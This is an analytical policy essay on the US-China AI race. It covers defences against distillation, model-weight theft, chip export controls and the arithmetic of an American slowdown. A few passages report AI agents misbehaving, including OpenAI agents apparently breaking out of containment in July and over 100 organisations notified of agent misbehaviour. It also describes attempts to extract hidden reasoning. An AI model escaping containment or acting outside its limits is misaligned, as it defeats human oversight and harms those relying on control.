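Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Claude gives users a summary instead. Both companies also run programs that look for extraction attempts. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little when new ones replace them. It can also demand proof of identity and ban anyone who does not provide it.

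ChinaTalk reports that defences against distillation have had large effects. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. At OpenAI, testers trying to recover the model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time before the new defences and less than 1% afterwards. Each company supplied its own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its safeguards.

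Cutting the text that followers can collect by 99% rather than 90% could matter a great deal. Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens (short pieces of text) are enough to distil R1, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A 90% cut would leave ten billion, more than twice what R1 required, but a 99% cut would leave one billion. The comparison is crude because different abilities need different amounts of data.

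Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some abilities better than others. It works well for a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number, since a student model learns little from the number alone. But in programming, the finished code is itself useful training material, and a follower can test whether it works. According to ChinaTalk, programming is where Chinese companies have gained most from following the leaders and come closest to the American frontier. It is also the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

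Copying can be prevented only as well as the least careful company prevents it. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which it considered less protected. IFP wants the government to help write common standards and to assure companies that they can share information about attacks without breaking antitrust law. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that American export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation.

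Stricter defences can annoy customers. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba*, Anthropic at first kept Fable 5's protections against distillation secret, then disclosed them after developers protested. The surest protection is not to sell a model. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which is not available to the general public, but few companies can afford to keep every good model from their customers.

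Analysts disagree about how much these measures can achieve. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped distillation and closed the gaps in its chip controls. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) predicted in July that the United States would not manage to stop distillation. Defences also cannot undo what followers have already learned. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) warns that each generation of American models that Chinese developers distil brings lasting gains to China's AI industry.

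The new defences may at least show whether Chinese companies stayed close through distillation or through their own efficiency. If distillation was the reason, the gap should widen now that they collect less data; otherwise it should change little. Tighter chip supplies will make the result harder to interpret, because they would widen the gap either way.

### Stealing the model itself

Distilling a model takes months and produces an imperfect copy, whereas a thief who steals the weights gets the model itself at once and can train away its safeguards. Punto Informatico emphasises that Alibaba obtained Claude's answers, not its weights. It also reports that the White House suspects China has already had access to Mythos, though someone can use a model without having its weights.

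A 2024 study by the research institute RAND is the usual baseline for assessing security at AI laboratories. Parrack cites its conclusion that frontier laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state and would probably need help to do so. That conclusion still held in August 2026, when IFP wrote that well-resourced, state-backed groups can steal model weights and that AI companies cannot prevent it.

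The remedy now has a design and a price. RAND has written guidelines for data centres at the two highest levels of its security scale, which are meant to withstand attacks by states. IFP cites RAND's estimate that a small trial facility would cost $37 million to $50 million and a full-scale one $277 million to $345 million. The largest American data-centre companies planned to spend about two thousand times the highest of these figures in 2026, so money is not the main obstacle. But such a facility would house a few very sensitive models for government use, and would not protect the much larger data centres where companies train their models and serve millions of customers. IFP adds that isolating models in this way would make it harder for an AI system to break out, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

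AI models are also becoming more valuable to steal. A stolen chatbot is out of date within a year, but a stolen model that could do AI research by itself would help the thief build its successors. IFP therefore expects foreign governments to make stealing such a model a priority.

Copying therefore limits the lead, however long the follower would take to catch up alone. Suppose a Chinese company would need 13 months to match a new American model by itself, but could make a good copy within five months of its release. If the American company releases the model two months after finishing it, the Chinese company is at most seven months behind. Faster American research would widen the gap in ability over those seven months, but it wouldn't delay the copy. If the Chinese company stole the model's weights, the delay would shrink to the time it takes to copy the files.

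Parrack calls a lead that a rival can take overnight "functionally illusory", and argues that slowing down would give American companies time to secure their laboratories. This is a good reason to slow down only if the companies use the time for security. A company that paused and left its weights exposed would give thieves longer to steal the best model in the world.

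## Chips, export controls and China's own production

Anyone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and far more chips to build its successor. Compute is therefore the part of the American lead that changes most slowly, and whether that part lasts depends on who can make AI chips in large numbers.

### Who makes what

Companies in the United States and allied countries lead at every difficult step.

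| Step | Main suppliers outside China | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and AMD, plus Google and Amazon for their own data centres | Huawei designs chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022 |
| Manufacturing | TSMC in Taiwan | SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer, and they perform worse |
| Printing machines | ASML in the Netherlands | China cannot buy ASML's best machines and has no equivalent |
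| Fast memory | Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | CXMT cannot yet make the most advanced type in large quantities |

Lithography machines print circuits by shining patterned light onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows finer lines. No other company has built an EUV machine. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines that print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

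An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor, because a fast processor is wasted if data reaches it too slowly. Anthropic regards China's inability to make this memory at scale as a major obstacle, alongside lithography.

Huawei can partly compensate by using more silicon. According to the AI Futures Project, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system needs about twice as much wafer and memory area as an Nvidia system with the same performance. That system used wafers from TSMC and memory from Samsung, so an all-Chinese version would probably cost more. The group tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without American controls.

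### The controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export controls. On 7 October 2022 it restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, computers containing them and the equipment to make them. It tightened the rules a year later, partly through *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory as part of a wider package. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, described the package as aimed at delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its chip industry. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for chip purchases. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Since then it has relaxed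 the controls on one older family of chips and tightened those on chips outside China.

### The chip China may buy

The best AI chip that China may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's newest. Trump approved its sale in December 2025. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The policy covers the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, but not Nvidia's later Blackwell and Rubin families.

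Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for selling H200 chips to China. Nvidia may ship no more than half as many to China and Macau as it ships to American customers, and the sales must not reduce the supply available to Americans. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and they incur a 25% tariff when they enter the country on their way to China.

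Beijing then imposed limits of its own. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) called deliveries negligible even though Washington had licensed more buyers. When the first chips arrived in August, the US allowed each company up to about 100,000, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Another 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, two anonymous sources told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, CNA).

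That stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. If that money had paid for 600,000 H200s, each would have cost $4,000. But Chinese companies recently ordered three million units of a less powerful Nvidia card, which has a list price of more than $11,000. Nvidia may have sold many of the stored chips earlier or may still own them, or the estimate may be too high.

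On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and left them out of its sales forecast. It did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, the best-known advocate of selling to China, was not in charge at the time. He returned as chief executive on 23 November, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

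### The rule of 16 November 2026

For several years, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could rent them in another country. A 2023 rule barred exporting the chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not explicitly mention renting out the chips' computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose quickly among the leading importers of AI chips.

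The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes most of this gap. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau will decide case by case. The restriction also covers chips already abroad. A data centre that later starts serving such customers needs a licence too, and a data centre that served them before the rule has 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

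"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of raw computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which is far too few to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading a training run across several buildings. It could perhaps still rent small, unconnected groups of chips for experiments or running finished models.

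The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them to China. Chips for American companies in those five countries are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. Another provision makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. Renting compute for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, requires no licence. This exemption could be hard to police because the same chips can also train language models.

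BIS may also have exceeded its authority. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the bureau used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, and had lobbied for a law to change this. The House passed such a bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, but the Senate had not passed it by May. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited these rentals all along. If a court disagreed, Chinese companies could regain one of their main sources of compute.

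The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is too early to measure its results. According to its announcement, the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it, which could affect how strictly BIS enforces it.

### How many chips leak through

Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027 and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If the United States closed both channels completely, China would lose about 40% of its compute. Assuming China's share includes rented and smuggled chips in those proportions, an American compute advantage of 9 to 1 would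 become 15 to 1. By the earlier formula, the lead would grow from about 10 months to about 13, with effective compute growing 13-fold a year.

The effect on frontier models could be larger, because Chinese companies appear to use rented chips for their most important work. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. But no government closes a smuggling route completely, and companies that lose rented chips can shift more of their remaining compute to research.

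The 7% figure is especially uncertain because smugglers hide their shipments, whereas renting leaves contracts and electricity bills. Individual cases suggest that the trade is large. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The case has yet to be proved, but the alleged total is slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales of H200-generation chips in its best-documented quarter.

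Chinese companies also bought chips openly through foreign subsidiaries. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, it left unclear whether those subsidiaries needed licences. Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* reported that officials closed this gap a year later, without requiring data centres to switch off chips they had already installed. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cited one industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in the meantime. One anonymous estimate is weak evidence, but Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, also thought the purchases had very likely been "at scale".

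Better enforcement would be cheap compared with what is at stake. The AI Futures Project put the BIS budget at about $200 million and cited a CNAS proposal to add $57 million for measures including a registry of AI chips and random inspections. The Supermicro case alone involves servers worth more than 40 times the proposed increase.

### When China could make its own

Controls on American chips matter less if China can make its own replacements. An analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which Anthropic cites, estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow, since its share would halve if its output rose by 50% while Nvidia's tripled. The comparison leaves out other Chinese manufacturers and the chips made by Google and Amazon. China has far more computing power than the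 4% figure suggests because so much of it comes from American chips.

If American enforcement of export controls remains mediocre, the AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s and thinks the American lead would shrink to almost nothing by 2030. Strict enforcement, extended to key equipment and components, could delay China's production until the late 2030s, and the group thinks the American lead would then last beyond 2035. The forecast rests on data from 2024 and 2025 and could be wrong in either direction. SMIC might learn to get more from its older machines, or war over Taiwan might cut off the factories Nvidia depends on.

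Past chip purchases protect a country's lead for less time than one might expect, because the world's stock of AI chips is growing quickly. Suppose the United States has 900 units of compute and adds 900 a year, while China starts with 100. The table shows the American advantage for three levels of Chinese production, ignoring imports and worn-out chips.

| Chinese output compared with American | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
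|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| One third | 4.5 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| Equal | 1.8 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

The ratio of American to Chinese chips moves towards the ratio of production. If Chinese factories could match American suppliers, most of a 9-to-1 advantage would disappear within a year, but nobody expects them to do so this decade. A compute lead should therefore outlast a pause of one or two years if chip supplies and controls stay as they are. A five-year pause would run until the end of 2031, and whether the lead survived it would depend on how well the United States had kept chipmaking equipment out of China.

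Stopping work on frontier models would not stop Chinese engineers from improving their factories, but it might slow them, since Anthropic expects advanced AI to speed up semiconductor research. American chipmakers would also lose that help.

China's main advantage is cheap, plentiful electricity. It can afford to run less efficient chips, but electricity doesn't make up for a shortage of them. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to find enough electricity for its data centres through 2028. China's advantage could become decisive in the 2030s if it has plenty of chips while American companies are waiting for power stations. A long pause would therefore bring the race closer to the conditions that most favour China.

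### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 to persuade Washington to tighten export controls. In the first, the United States has stopped most smuggling, remote access and distillation, and China's chipmakers remain years behind. American models lead by 12 to 24 months, so China cannot match a breakthrough from 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules for AI, and Washington has more leverage over Beijing.

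In the second scenario, the gaps stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to work faster across its economy and armed forces. It can also export its own older chips because American ones supply its home market. Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres across poorer countries. China could gain the advantage without having the best model.

Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, and its two scenarios leave out other plausible futures. China might catch up by building better factories even if the United States enforces its controls well, or the two governments could agree to limits while American companies are still ahead. The US government has since adopted one of Anthropic's main requests, the control on foreign data centres, so the next two years will partly test the first scenario.

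### Do the controls slow China now?

The best evidence that export controls limit China's compute is that Chinese executives openly complain about not having enough. Anthropic quotes one, from a large Chinese data-centre company, who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market.

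But that price had tripled over a year in which Washington made the H200 legal to sell, so American controls on the H200 cannot explain the rise. Growing demand for AI and Beijing's import limits probably each explain part of it. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) relays the view of Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise that China had largely refused to accept H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them.

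Critics of the controls can also point out that Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier. Anthropic answers that Chinese companies kept up by using smuggled and rented chips and by distillation, which suggests that the controls are badly enforced rather than useless. Anthropic's reading is the better one, since the companies would not pay such high prices for chips or train their models abroad if they had adequate chips at home. The controls do slow China, though part of the current chip shortage is Beijing's own choice.

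### Do they speed up China's own industry?

Huang argued for months that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the H200 sales in similar terms, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On this view, Huawei loses a customer with every Nvidia chip sold in China, along with the money and experience it needs to improve. James reports that Chinese chips have now captured the home market and that the H200 came too late to win it back.

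Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cost the company $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Nvidia expects no effect on total revenue, because other customers are waiting for its chips. If so, each new chip Nvidia sells to China might otherwise have gone to an American company.

China's drive for independence also began before the controls. Anthropic notes that the Made in China 2025 plan and the national chip investment fund are both years older than the controls. The executive who welcomed American chips dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's own efforts. In 2026, Beijing turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell and told companies to prefer Chinese processors for running their models, which supports his view.

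This shows that selling chips no longer weakens China's resolve, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the shock of 2022. Chan, who compared the resulting programme to the Manhattan Project, may well be right that the shock made Chinese leaders more determined. Chip controls give Huawei more customers, but controls on chipmaking equipment and memory limit how many it can serve. A ban on American chips combined with weak equipment controls would help China most. The argument about self-sufficiency is therefore a better reason to enforce the equipment controls than to sell more chips.

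### An obstacle to agreement, or something to trade?

China publicly reacted with anger to the November rule. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who said the rule ran counter to understandings between the two sides. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Such language supports the view that nobody can ask Beijing to trust an AI agreement while trying to deprive its AI companies of chips.

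China can also retaliate. In December 2024 it answered the Biden administration's chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors, satellites and weapons. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. It suspended the ban after Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in 2025.

Yet on 24 November, days after the new rule took effect, China extended that suspension to 27 January 2027. It could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg that China was waiting patiently to see what Washington wanted to do, but still had "many options". The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero of the bank Natixis thinks stopping further controls is "very important for China", according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.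 So Beijing cares enough about the controls to bargain over them, and the controls have not ended the talks so far.

But the United States gains nothing in a negotiation from controls it will never relax. Anthropic wants to keep the controls tight and expects the resulting lead to give Washington leverage, but does not say which restrictions it would give up. The AI Futures Project, which also favours strict enforcement, suggests an administration wanting better relations should use its goodwill to negotiate a treaty on AI development.

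The H200 has proved a poor bargaining tool because Beijing distrusts a supplier that can cut it off and Washington cannot take chips back after delivery. Rented compute may be easier to trade. BIS can already license it case by case, and the operator of a data centre outside China could end the service if Beijing broke its promises. Beijing might value rented compute less than chips on its own soil because the service could be cut off.

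## What happens to a lead during a pause

Compute advantages take years to build or lose, but a lead in models can disappear within months if the leader stops work. Under Amodei's rule, American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. This limits how much progress they can give up, not how long they can take to give it up, so a partial slowdown can last longer than a full stop.

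### The basic calculation

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose China keeps today's pace while the West runs at a fraction *f* of its own. Each month China gains one month of progress and the West gains only *f*, so the gap shrinks by 1 − *f*. A lead of *G* months is gone after

months until parity = *G* / (1 − *f*)

If China keeps drafting, *G* is about 7 months, the average measured gap between released models. If it cannot draft at all, *G* is about 13.5 months, the estimated unassisted lag. ChinaTalk guesses that American companies are two months further ahead in unreleased models, which would raise these figures to 9 and 15.5 months.

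| Western pace | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 9 months | Lead of 13.5 months | Lead of 15.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 7 | 9 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| Half speed | 14 | 18 | 27 | 31 |
| Three-quarter speed | 28 | 36 | 54 | 62 |

After a three-year unilateral stop, China would be 29 months ahead if it had started 7 months behind, and 22.5 months ahead if it had started 13.5 months behind. Counting the two hidden months reduces those leads to 27 and 20.5 months. This adjustment clearly applies to the 7-month lag, because Epoch AI's measurement dates models by their release, but it may not apply to the 13.5-month lag, which is calculated from compute and does not depend on release dates.

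All the slowdowns in a column add the same amount of extra time. With a 7-month lead, the West can stop for 7 months or run at three-quarter speed for 28. In those 28 months it makes 21 months of progress, so it ends up 7 months behind where it would have been, just as it would after a full stop. The slowdowns differ in when the extra time comes and which models researchers have while they use it.

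If AI's help nearly doubles a company's pace, as METR found at Anthropic, a ban on using AI in AI research might roughly halve the West's pace.

### When China has nobody left to follow

China keeps up its current pace partly by learning from the models American companies release. A full stop would end those releases, so it would be inconsistent to assume that China could keep advancing this way. The existing models could help Chinese laboratories reach the American level but not pass it.

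If drafting saves effort only on advances that someone else has already made, China would draw level after 7 months and stay about equal until month 13.5, when its own research and compute could take it further. After three years it would be 22.5 months ahead rather than 29, even if it copied freely at the start. In a half-speed slowdown, drafting would keep China close behind but could not put it ahead, so China would take the lead only after 27 months.

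AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, gives a similar estimate. It puts the raw American lead at 4 to 8 months but, for the same reason, estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. An essay called *America First* goes further, suggesting that slowing American models might slow progress everywhere, even without a treaty. By its own description, its evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets". It sensibly proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability derives from American ones.

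The period of equality could be much shorter. A laboratory that has copied a strong model can use it as a research assistant, and that help continues past the old frontier. The 13.5-month figure also depends on the disputed 16-to-1 compute ratio. If the true ratio is closer to 3.5 to 1, the unassisted lag is only about six months, and China would barely slow down when it reached the frontier.

### If China speeds up or slows down

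China's pace also depends on its chips. The earlier figure of 13-fold annual growth in effective compute combines a fourfold gain from better software with about 3.25-fold growth in the amount of compute. The table applies those rates to China, changing one at a time, and assumes the West makes no progress.

| Change in China | Pace compared with today | Months to close a gap of 7 | Months to close a gap of 13.5 |
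|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7 | 13.5 |
| Compute stops growing | 54% | 13 | 25 |
| Compute grows 6.5-fold a year | 127% | 5.5 | 11 |
| Software improves twice as fast | 154% | 4.5 | 9 |

Even if China's compute stopped growing entirely, the West could therefore pause for only about twice as long. In practice, software would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

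The last row shows what could happen if AI began to speed up Chinese research as much as it has sped up Anthropic's. If the whole calculation is too optimistic, this is the most likely reason. Existing American models may provide much of that speed-up, since Chinese programmers can use them or copies of them.

Epoch AI points out that a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold if an efficiency gain helps both sides equally. During a pause, however, only China would be using new methods to build better models, so even methods known to everyone would help it catch up.

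### What the West would have when it resumed

A country that stops improving its models can keep building data centres. Suppose American compute keeps growing 3.25-fold a year during a year-long full stop, but American software becomes no more efficient. On the same assumptions, the year's new hardware would add about 5.5 months of progress once a company trained a model on it. If China started 7 months behind, it would be 5 months ahead at the end of the year, and the first new American model would bring the two countries roughly level.

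During a three-year pause, about 16.5 months of progress would accumulate. This would reduce China's lead from 29 months to 12.5, or from 22.5 months to 6. American companies could reduce it further by learning from Chinese laboratories, which publish much of their work.

These figures are generous to the West after the first year. They assume American compute grows 34-fold in three years while companies have no better models to sell, and investors would probably not pay for that growth. But the AI Futures Project notes that people would still find cheaper ways to run existing models during a pause, and that companies might stockpile training data to use when it ended.

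The unused compute that lets the West catch up is also a danger. The AI Futures Project calls it "dry tinder" because companies could suddenly use all of it for AI research and set off very rapid progress. The first new model after a one-year stop might be 5.5 months of progress ahead of the last one, and after a three-year stop, 16.5 months ahead. Researchers would have had more time to prepare, but they would face a bigger jump. The group considers this a smaller problem for a short domestic slowdown than for a long international one.

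If a country paused AI development, researchers who want to build the best model in the world might leave. Qian reports that at present researchers mostly move from China to the United States. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have too little compute for researchers to try many ideas. She concludes that a brain drain would not change progress at the frontier during a slowdown of likely length.

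That is convincing for a pause of a few months but less so for one of three years. High pay, plentiful compute and frontier work keep researchers in the United States, and a full stop would end the frontier work and perhaps reduce the pay. American immigration policy could do more damage than a pause. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* warns that the Trump administration could squander the lead by pushing Chinese researchers out. By Qian's figures, researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025.

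### Limiting what laboratories can use

Few serious proposals involve a complete stop. ChinaTalk examines two milder measures, the first of which is to limit what companies put into their research, such as compute or help from AI. Its author concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead under such limits, but probably not all of it, and could therefore regulate AI without an agreement with China.

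The main reason is that each step up in ability takes several times as much compute as the last, so giving up a large share of compute sets a laboratory back less than one might expect. By the earlier formula for converting compute into months, a laboratory that gave up half its compute would have a one-time setback of about three months. Its research would also slow. If research speed varies with the square root of compute, as in Parrack's analysis, software would improve at 71% of its former rate and overall progress would continue at about 84% of its former rate. If China kept today's pace, a 7-month lead would shrink to 4 months and then last about two more years.

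Parrack argues that the United States need not fall behind. A leading American laboratory, with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and about 1.9 times the research speed, could match that counterpart with 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. It could instead use 57% of its compute for research, twice the amount its rival uses, and still extend its lead.

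This argument holds for discovering better methods, but it leaves out the size of the models. If a laboratory with 3.5 times its rival's compute cuts its research and training to the rival's level, it gives up an advantage of about six months, which is nearly all of the measured lead. Cutting only to twice the rival's level would give up between two and three months. The argument still shows that the United States could avoid falling far behind, because it could use more compute again whenever it needed to.

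Parrack also thinks steady work might be as fast as a sprint, since accidents cause delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Careful work could save some of that time, but a year at half speed loses six months of progress, so the slower pace would have to prevent several such setbacks to make up for the delay.

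How severe a limit is depends heavily on which input it covers. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while the share used for later stages of training grew from about 5% to 55%. A ban on pretraining alone would leave companies with most of their ways to improve a model. Anthropic is therefore giving up much less by postponing its next pretraining run than it would by halting research for six weeks.

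The AI Futures Project proposes a far stricter limit. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, and they would publish most of the results and code from that research. Nobody would need to decide what counts as safety work, because a company that used this share to improve its models would also be helping its competitors. Only 5% would remain for making models more capable, though the group assumes that safety research would accidentally contribute the equivalent of another 5%. If companies now use at least half their compute for research, a drop to this combined 10% is at least a fivefold cut, equivalent to a delay of at least 7.5 months, which would erase the whole measured US lead.

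The group's alternative is to bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. This would slow companies most when AI was improving fastest, which is when a slowdown would be most useful. But Chinese laboratories are only seven to nine months behind. If they were free to use their newest models, they might have AI assistants as good as the Americans' or slightly better, though they could run fewer of them.

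### What could go wrong

Parrack raises three objections to relying on compute. China might pool its compute when the United States could not, export controls might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling China's compute would have the largest effect. Suppose again that the United States has 900 units of compute, of which its leading laboratory has 140, and China has 100. If China put all of its compute into one project, the American laboratory would have only 1.4 times as much compute and would do research only about 1.2 times as fast as the Chinese project. To pool its compute, China would have to take chips from customers and persuade rival companies to merge their work. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, it begins to do this in 2026. Chinese laboratories still seem to compete for scarce chips, but a long American pause would give Beijing time to change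 that.

If export controls failed and China's compute doubled, the American lead would shrink by about three months. Most of the near-term danger comes from rented chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they provide a fifth of China's compute and a third of what it can use for frontier models, and that the November rule adds six months to the American lead. By the earlier formula, losing a third of its compute would set China's models back only about two months at first. The other four months would have to come from denying China chips it could otherwise have rented later. The benefit depends on enforcement, which is in doubt now that Jensen Huang is back in charge of Nvidia.

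Accidentally losing the lead is the hardest of these problems to rule out, because nobody can measure the lead precisely. The AI Futures Project answers that the United States can speed up again if China is about to overtake it, but that takes time. If officials need two months to agree that China is catching up, and a company needs three more to train a better model, the United States has to start five months before China catches up. A full stop could then last only 2 months with a 7-month lead, or 8.5 months with a 13.5-month lead. Slowing development instead of stopping it leaves more room for error, because teams are already working and training runs are already under way.

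The harm from falling behind for a few months is also uncertain. RAND describes two views of a lead in artificial general intelligence. In the first, rivals can imitate and invest, so early advantages erode, and the United States could catch up just as China can now. In the second, the advantage reinforces itself, and whoever is ahead at the critical moment may stay ahead permanently.

### Holding back finished models

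The second measure ChinaTalk examines is a longer release delay for safety testing. If drafting gains China about six months, delaying releases by another six months would deprive Chinese laboratories of about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects the true American lead to hold and perhaps grow.

Suppose an American company releases a model two months after finishing it, and China matches it seven months after the release. The true gap, counted from when the model was finished, is nine months, and the visible gap, counted from its release, is seven. If the company delays the release by another six months, a Chinese laboratory that depended on copying would match the model 15 months after it was finished, while one working alone would match it after about 13.5. The true gap therefore grows to about 13.5 months, but the visible gap shrinks to about 5.5 because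 the release comes in month 8.

If every American company suddenly delayed its next release by six months while Chinese companies kept releasing models, the visible lead would fall from seven months to about one before American releases resumed. The reaction to Kimi K3 in July suggests many people would conclude the United States had lost. Officials would need access to the unreleased models to know otherwise.

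According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. This is not strong evidence against ChinaTalk's argument, because OpenAI and Google can build frontier models without copying Anthropic's and so had no reason to slow down while it waited. A delay that applied to all three companies would not have let OpenAI and Google catch up in this way.

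ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue under either measure, but doubts that all of it would go to their Chinese competitors, who may lack the chips to serve many more customers. A bigger weakness is that release delays protect only against copying from public models, not against spies stealing the weights, and a stolen copy is worth more the longer the model stays secret. Because companies can still use the model internally, release delays may also preserve the lead without reducing the risk of losing control.

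### A few months or several years

A country that can delay for only about a year must decide when to do so. The AI Futures Project would begin aggressive pacing when AI can fully automate software engineering, to the point that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI. The group's members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. They argue that delay is more useful then because the risks are higher and the models can help with safety research. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing today would do much good, but all favour trying a moderate version now to learn how it works.

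Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also prefers a slowdown to a stop. In the subtitle of a March 2026 post, he calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". In August he discussed with ChinaTalk why a pause would not work but a coordinated slowdown might, according to the programme notes for *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*. He does see a need for more time. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) starts from the observation that AI is moving too fast for most institutions, including governments.

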